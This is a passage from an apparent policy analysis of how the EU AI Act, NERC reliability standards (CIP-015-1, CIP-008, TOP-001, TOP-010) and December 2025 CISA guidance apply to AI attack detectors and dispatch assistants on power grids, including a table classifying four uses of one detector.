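Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector that reads network traffic and alerts security analysts clearly fits, and the European Commission gives almost exactly this example of a system that isn't high-risk. The case is harder when the same output reaches the dispatcher and helps determine which power stations run. For example, the detector might mark one meter on a line as false, and an assistant might then drop that reading, recalculate the flow and recommend moving 25 MW of generation.

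There are good arguments for calling this system high-risk:

- Its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity.
- The Commission's own list of high-risk systems includes one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns.
- Where several AI systems together materially influence a decision, the Commission treats them as one. A vendor couldn't avoid the rules by selling the detector and the assistant separately.
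- Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", according to the Commission, so adding an approval button changes nothing.

The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but the Commission says this doesn't cover a specific recommendation.

The main counterargument is that the detector doesn't protect anything directly. The Commission excludes systems that merely inform or support people, and it says to consider whether a backup would prevent the damage anyway, as protection relays usually would on a grid. The amendment also supports this argument, because it makes the provider's stated purpose decisive and excludes systems meant solely to assist users.

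Two of the Commission's examples support this side. In one, a system warns the control centre of a coming outage and the operator switches loads to prevent it. In the other, a system detects anomalies in grid data so that an operator can check them. The Commission considers neither system high-risk, because both only give the operator more to consider.

The second of these is very hard to distinguish from the anomaly detector on the high-risk list. The Commission may mean to separate live decisions from later improvements to the grid, since it mentions such improvements as one use of the excluded system. But it also relies on an operator checking the anomalies, even though it says elsewhere that human involvement is irrelevant.

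Another exclusion covers components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. Read literally, this would exclude every attack detector, since an attacker is presumably a third party. But the Commission counts cameras and drone controls that guard a site's perimeter as high-risk, although they also serve to stop third parties.

The Commission's argument in the outage example, that a wrong warning creates no outage, is weakest during an attack. An operator may cut off customers to relieve an overload that exists only on the screen. The attacker may also have disabled the relays that normally serve as a backup.

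For these reasons, the case for classifying a detector as high-risk seems stronger once its output is used to make a specific recommendation about running the grid. The table shows how the draft would probably apply to one detector in four uses at a company with critical status.

| How the company uses the detector | Probable class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It alerts security analysts to suspicious traffic | Not high-risk | Solely cybersecurity |
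| It also marks doubtful readings for the dispatcher to check | Unclear, perhaps not high-risk | The Commission's examples conflict |
| An assistant uses its output to recommend switching or moving generation | Arguably high-risk | The combined system influences the decision |
| It blocks a command that would overload a line | Probably high-risk | It directly protects equipment |

If a product falls under the high-risk rules because dispatchers see its output, some vendors will show the output only to security analysts, and the evidence of an attack will stay split between the two groups. Under a more lenient classification, the Act would not require human oversight of the assistants most able to mislead a dispatcher.

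A system's classification depends first on the purpose its provider states. A power company can change that classification without meaning to. Under Article 25, a company that puts a system sold for another purpose to a high-risk use becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. A power company should therefore settle the classification with the vendor before connecting a detector to a dispatch assistant. It can also require in the purchase contract that the product meet the high-risk rules, whichever class it falls into.

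### North American reliability standards

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the companies that run the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In the United States, the standards need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which in June 2025 approved CIP-015-1, a standard on monitoring inside control networks. Many companies watch mainly the traffic that crosses the boundary of a control network, so they may miss an intruder who is already inside. The new standard requires companies to collect data on the connections, devices and communications inside the boundary, use at least one method to detect anomalies, and evaluate what they find to decide what to do next.

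The requirement applies to systems that NERC's rules rate as high-impact, and to medium-impact systems that people can reach from outside networks. Low-impact sites are exempt. Control centres have until 1 October 2028 to comply, and the other covered sites have until 1 October 2030.

A company can meet CIP-015-1 with or without machine learning. The standard sets no false-alarm rate and doesn't require companies to test with staged attacks or show dispatchers the alarms. It covers network traffic rather than physical measurements, so a company could comply and still miss nearly all attacks that only falsify values, as happened with the traffic-only detector that Hoque and colleagues tested.

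The incident-reporting standard, CIP-008, is already in force. A company must notify the E-ISAC and, in the United States, the government within one hour of determining that a reportable incident has happened. For an attempted attack, it has until the end of the next day. Both deadlines run from the company's determination rather than the detector's alarm. This is sensible when nearly all alarms are false, but a wrong diagnosis can delay a report indefinitely. Under a similar rule, the one-hour deadline would not have applied to the smaller Polish plant, because its staff blamed contractors.

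Operators already have much of the authority they need. The standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator (the company) to keep its part of the grid reliable by acting itself or by instructing others, who must obey unless the instruction is unsafe, physically impossible or illegal. The company must also let its control-room operators approve planned outages of its monitoring and communication equipment, so security staff can't schedule work that interrupts the operators' view of the grid without their approval. These requirements don't expressly settle who may cut a control network's connections during an attack, so each company must decide that in its own response plan.

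TOP-010 comes closest to setting a rule about the display, though it doesn't mention AI. It requires companies to have criteria for judging the quality of real-time data and to show that quality to operators. A company could reasonably use this to show which readings a detector has marked as doubtful, though the standard doesn't require a detector. TOP-010 also requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed. FirstEnergy's operators had no such monitor in 2003. A separate attack detector isn't obviously part of that alarm software, so if the detector stops working, a company may have no duty under this standard to tell operators.

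### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is entirely advisory and covers power grids and other industrial systems.

The agencies recommend keeping a person in the loop for important decisions. They hold the company that runs the equipment responsible for its safety, even if a vendor supplied the AI, and they advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The assistant for the Greek grid meets that standard because its language model can pick a tool but can't operate a breaker.

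The guidance warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the ability to run equipment by hand, a skill the Ukrainian companies relied on in 2015. It recommends training to preserve this skill. Article 14 covers a person's ability to oversee the AI, but has no direct equivalent for the ability to work without it.

The agencies advise companies to ensure that an AI system can fail without disrupting essential operations, and to include its failure in their emergency plans. For example, a company could rehearse a shift in which its attack detector stops working and the dispatcher relies on telephone readings and the neighbouring company's meters. A company can make such advice binding on a vendor through the purchase contract, for example by requiring that staff be able to disconnect the detector without losing SCADA.
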